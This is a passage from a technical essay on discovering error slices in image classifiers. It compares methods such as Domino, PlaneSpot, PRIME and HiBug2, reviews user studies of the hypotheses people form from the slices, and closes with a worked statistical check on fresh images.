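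They reply that developers can build concept models on top of existing networks, and the linear map is one way to do this. Moayeri and colleagues translated a ResNet-50's features into CLIP's space, measured their similarity to 28 attribute names and trained a new final layer on those similarities. The resulting model classified ten kinds of object with 93.8% accuracy, close to the 94.5% of a linear classifier given the true attributes. CB-SLICE could then cluster the attribute scores, and the rest of the network would not need retraining. Some of the new final layer's errors would be its own, so a developer would have to check how many the original classifier shares.

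## Do the scores measure what a person would recognise?

Precision-at-10 and the discovery rate compare a group of images with a list that the experimenters already have. A developer has no such list, so they look at the group, decide what its images have in common and act on that, for example by collecting more similar pictures. High scores are of little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from the groups. Singla and colleagues' user studies of Barlow tested whether people could describe a feature, but not whether the classifier failed on what they described.

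### What people concluded from the groups

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested the conclusions directly. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in COCO photographs, without planting any failures. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four groups from Domino, which searched CLIP embeddings, four from PlaneSpot, which searched the classifier's own features, and four random samples of errors as a baseline, making 60 groups in all.

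Fifteen computer science students with some background in machine learning each examined 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they saw 20 images with the errors outlined in red, wrote one hypothesis about where the classifier does worse, such as "broccoli on pizza", and marked the images that matched it. Three students examined each group, and together the students wrote 180 hypotheses.

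To test a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank the test images of the same object by similarity to the description. They checked the top-ranked images by hand and kept up to 40 that matched it, without knowing which method had produced the hypothesis or which images the classifier had got wrong. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the 100 images closest to a plain caption such as "a photo of broccoli". They dropped hypotheses with fewer than 15 matching images, which left 136.

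They also repeated the test in two other ways. One compared the matching images with all test images of the object. The other did the same but changed the CLIP search to look for images closer to the hypothesis than to the plain caption.

| Groups shown | Correct: main test | Correct: compared with all images | Correct: changed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot, own features | 49% | 41% | 67% |
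| Domino, CLIP | 73% | 53% | 89% |

Domino beat the random errors in every version, while PlaneSpot's advantage over them was never statistically significant. Domino's lead over PlaneSpot was significant only with the changed search. The ranking favours CLIP, which Domino uses, but the two methods also cluster differently, so the embedding may not explain Domino's lead.

The large differences between columns show how much the scores depend on the comparison images. The classifier detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 images closest to the plain caption, but in only 58% of all broccoli images. If it were right on 60% of "broccoli on pizza" images, that would be a failure of 28 points under the main test but slightly better than average under the second version. The scores also depended on how matching images were found. In a trial with five hypotheses, the classifier was right on 47% of the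 matches from the original search and 30% of those from the changed search.

Using CLIP to find the matches could also favour Domino, because CLIP may retrieve fewer good examples of a property it represents poorly. But about equal numbers of Domino's and PlaneSpot's hypotheses had enough matches to be kept, so the exclusions probably didn't produce Domino's lead. The matches came from the same test set as the groups, so some may have been images that participants had already seen, which would make hypotheses look more accurate than they were.

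Participants found more in common among the images from Domino and PlaneSpot than among the random errors. On average, their descriptions matched 12.9 of the 20 images for Domino, 12.8 for PlaneSpot and 8.8 for random errors. A coherence score would therefore rate Domino and PlaneSpot about the same. But for these two methods, descriptions that matched more images were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two methods.

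Johnson and colleagues suggest that a coherent group can still mislead because the methods select for high error rates. A method can return 20 failures from a large group that the classifier mostly gets right, and a person looking at those 20 images cannot tell that the classifier usually succeeds on the group. Several participants asked to see more images to test their descriptions.

People also disagreed about what the groups showed. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three differed for 30%. The participants were students looking at images of everyday objects, and a radiologist looking at X-rays might do better.

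Automatic captions have similar problems. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) used Domino to caption failures in six ImageNet categories, then collected 50 matching web images for each usable caption. They compared the results with those from AdaVision, their own tool, in which a person repeatedly revises a description after seeing how the classifier does on new images. The table gives the average failure rates.

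| Images | ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain caption, such as "a photo of a broom" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, two captioning methods | 8.6% and 7.3% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Domino's captions selected harder images than the plain captions did, but AdaVision's descriptions selected much harder images. These figures leave out captions that were nonsensical or named the wrong object, which made up 62% of captions with one captioning method and 33% with the other. Even a sensible caption might not describe the cause of the errors. For example, the larger network failed on only 10% of new images that matched "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom".

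### Tagging the images first

In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) argue that the embedding is part of the problem, because images that are close together in it may have little in common that a person would name. They compared CLIP distances between CelebA faces with the 40 attributes people had labelled in them. Two random faces were 9.49 apart on average, and two faces that shared at least five attributes were 8.89 apart. A pair sharing at least five attributes was farther apart than a random pair 34% of the time. On bird photographs with 312 possible attributes, the figure was 30% for pairs sharing at least 15 and 12% for pairs sharing at least 24.

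This shows that a CLIP cluster will often contain images that lack the property most of the others share. Clustering may still work, since two faces with five attributes in common can differ in many others, and a failure slice may depend on one obvious property such as snow. Rezaei and colleagues tested only CLIP, so their result is not evidence about whether a classifier's own features follow meaning more closely.

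Their method, PRIME, doesn't cluster at all. A tagging model lists what is in each image, such as "grass" or "night", and PRIME then tries combinations of up to four tags within each category. If A(S) is the accuracy on images with all the tags in S, and A_c is the accuracy on the whole category, PRIME returns the combination when

A(S) ≤ A_c − a, and A(S without t) ≥ A(S) + b for every tag t in S.

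In the main experiment, *a* was 30 percentage points, and each combination needed at least 30 images. The second condition removes unnecessary tags by requiring that dropping any tag raise accuracy by at least *b*, which was 10 points for pairs, 5 for triples and 2.5 for sets of four.

For apes, PRIME returned the tags "hang", "branch" and "black". On new images, the classifier was right on 41% of apes with all three tags, 55% to 56% of those with any two and 69% to 73% of those with any one. Across 17 animal categories, PRIME found 132 tag combinations. For about 86% of them, accuracy on new images was at least 25 percentage points below the category's accuracy. These results are better evidence than a coherence score because they show whether the description predicts failures.

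Rezaei and colleagues also report that PRIME's descriptions fit their images better than Domino's. This result is less convincing because they measured the fit with CLIP-type models. PRIME's descriptions always include the category name, which probably raises their similarity to the images. Domino's descriptions can omit it, as in "a photo of the titanic sinking" for foxes.

*HiBug2* takes the same approach but uses GPT to choose the attributes. GPT compares pairs of images from the dataset and proposes properties that might cause errors. These cover the main object, the background and the whole image, including sharpness and lighting. GPT then gives every image one tag per attribute, and a search lists all combinations of tags that match at least ten images. The search is fast because adding a tag never increases the number of matches, so once a combination matches too few images, the search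 can skip every longer combination that contains it.

*HiBug2* tests classifiers on five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. It reports 1,086 failing combinations for a ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP used as a classifier and 384 for BLIP, another image-text model. For example, BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture included a man-made object such as a zoo fence.

Many of the combinations overlap, and some probably failed by chance. A combination counted as failing if its accuracy was more than 20 points below average. A classifier that is right 78% of the time, as the ResNet-18 was in a later test, will get at least five out of ten images wrong about 5% of the time by chance. Among 1,000 combinations of ten images each, about 50 would count as failing even if the tags had no effect on accuracy.

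The tags were still useful for choosing new training data. Adding 500 images that matched the worst combinations raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for 500 random images.

The main argument against tagging first is that it can find only failures that the tagger's vocabulary covers. InfEmbed grouped vine snakes with analog clocks because the snakes resembled clock hands. A tagger would list "snake" for some of those images and "clock" for others. An embedding can group such images before anyone has named what they share. Rezaei and colleagues also expect PRIME to work less well in specialised fields until suitable taggers exist.

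Tagging mistakes also add up. On 100 butterfly photographs, PRIME's tagger found about 82% of the tags that applied. If its misses were independent, it would find all three tags in only about 55% of the images that should have them. The tags also come from a model unconnected to the classifier, so Konforti and colleagues' objection to CLIP's explanations applies to them too. In their tests, HiBug2 had lower precision-at-10 than Domino on three of four datasets. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which is about image generators, adds that tag-based methods are limited to what the evaluation images contain and have difficulty isolating the exact factor behind a failure.

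### Measuring coherence in the space that was searched

Some researchers try to score coherence without people or planted slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* proposes a score that links each image to its nearest neighbours in an embedding and counts the links inside a group S:

MC(S) = (1/|S|) Σ qᵢⱼ,

where the sum covers all pairs of images in the group and qᵢⱼ marks nearest neighbours, as in MCSD. The difficulty is that the neighbours depend on the embedding, which in the main experiments was CLIP.

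Suppose a classifier fails on dark photographs, and its own features place four dark photographs of dogs close together. One dog is in snow, one on a beach, one in a forest and one on a sofa. CLIP sorts photographs by setting, so it places these four far apart and puts four snow scenes together. The scores below use three neighbours per image.

| Group | Errors | Compactness in CLIP | Compactness in own features |
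|---|---|---|---|
| Four dark photographs | 3 of 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Four snow scenes | 1 of 4 | 3 | 0 |

Both groups have a property that a person can name, yet the search of the classifier's own features and the search of CLIP each look worthless when measured in the other representation.

All four methods in the published comparison searched CLIP, so this didn't give any of them an advantage through its choice of embedding. It did favour MCSD, which maximises almost the same quantity. On planted slices, the score mostly ranked the methods in the same order as precision-at-10, which gives it some support. The exception was correlation slices, where Spotlight's groups were more compact than Domino's (4.78 versus 4.14) but had lower precision. In CelebA, compactness also rose whenever a group became more specific, for example from blond people to blond women. But CLIP represents hair colour and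 gender well, so these checks can't show how the score behaves for a property that CLIP misses.

The problem also arises with representations other than CLIP. Konforti and colleagues rank CB-SLICE's groups partly by how similar their images are in the same concept space that the method clustered. That is a reasonable way to decide which of its groups to look at first, but it would be an unfair way to compare CB-SLICE with a method that searched another space.

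### Real failures that count as mistakes

Testing against planted slices avoids this circularity, but it penalises methods for finding anything else. Suppose experimenters test a classifier on 1,000 photographs of dogs, after planting a failure on the 100 snow scenes. The classifier gets 40 of the snow scenes wrong, but it also gets 48 of the 80 night scenes wrong. Nobody planned or labelled the night failure, so a method that finds it is penalised.

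Suppose a classifier fails on snow scenes, which are the planted slice, and fails even more often on night scenes, which were not planted. One method returns the snow scenes and the night scenes. Another splits the snow scenes into two groups and returns both. Both methods recover the planted slice, so both have a discovery rate of 1. But the first method has a false discovery rate of 50%, because the night scenes count as a false discovery, while the second has a rate of zero despite missing them. If each method could return only one group, a method that chose the night scenes would score zero even though it had found the worse failure.

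It's hard to know which embedding this favours overall. Planted slices in photographs usually have names, which should help CLIP, whereas a classifier's own features may bring out failures that nobody has named. SpotCheck largely avoids the problem, but planting by mislabelling may favour the classifier's own features. *HiBug2* argues that failure slices have no ground truth, because different people name the same images differently. The names do lack a ground truth, but anyone can measure whether a classifier fails more often on images that fit a given name.

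### A check with fresh images

The measurement works for any representation, because it uses only the classifier's answers. Liu and colleagues define an error attribute as a property for which, within one true category,

error rate with the property ≫ error rate without it.

A developer looks at a group and describes the suspected property precisely enough that someone else could sort photographs by it. They then collect new photographs of the same category, with and without the property, from the same kinds of source. Someone who hasn't seen the classifier's answers should do the sorting. It's best not to choose the images with the encoder that produced the group, since even a small change to a CLIP search can affect the accuracy considerably.

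Suppose the suspected property is snow, and the developer collects 100 new photographs of huskies in snow and 100 without snow. The classifier gets 31 of the snow scenes wrong and 16 of the others. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 100 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 100) ≈ 0.059,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27 points. The classifier very probably does worse on huskies in snow. With only 25 photographs of each kind and similar error rates, the interval would include zero.

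Snow may still not be the cause of the errors. If many of the snow scenes are also low in contrast, the developer can sort the same 200 photographs by contrast and count the errors again to see whether low contrast might explain them instead.

| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 28 of 70 wrong (40%) | 8 of 20 wrong (40%) |
| Normal contrast | 3 of 30 wrong (10%) | 8 of 80 wrong (10%) |

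Snow makes no difference at either level of contrast. The snow group led the developer to a real failure, but the evidence now suggests that contrast is the cause, so more photographs of snow in bright sunshine would probably not fix it. Some of these counts are small, so a second set with equal numbers of each combination would give a firmer answer.

To compare representations, a developer can run the same check on the top groups from each and count how many of the suspected properties pass. The more properties they test, the more likely one is to pass by luck. With 20 properties that make no difference, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is about 64%, so any property that passes needs a second test on another set of new photographs.
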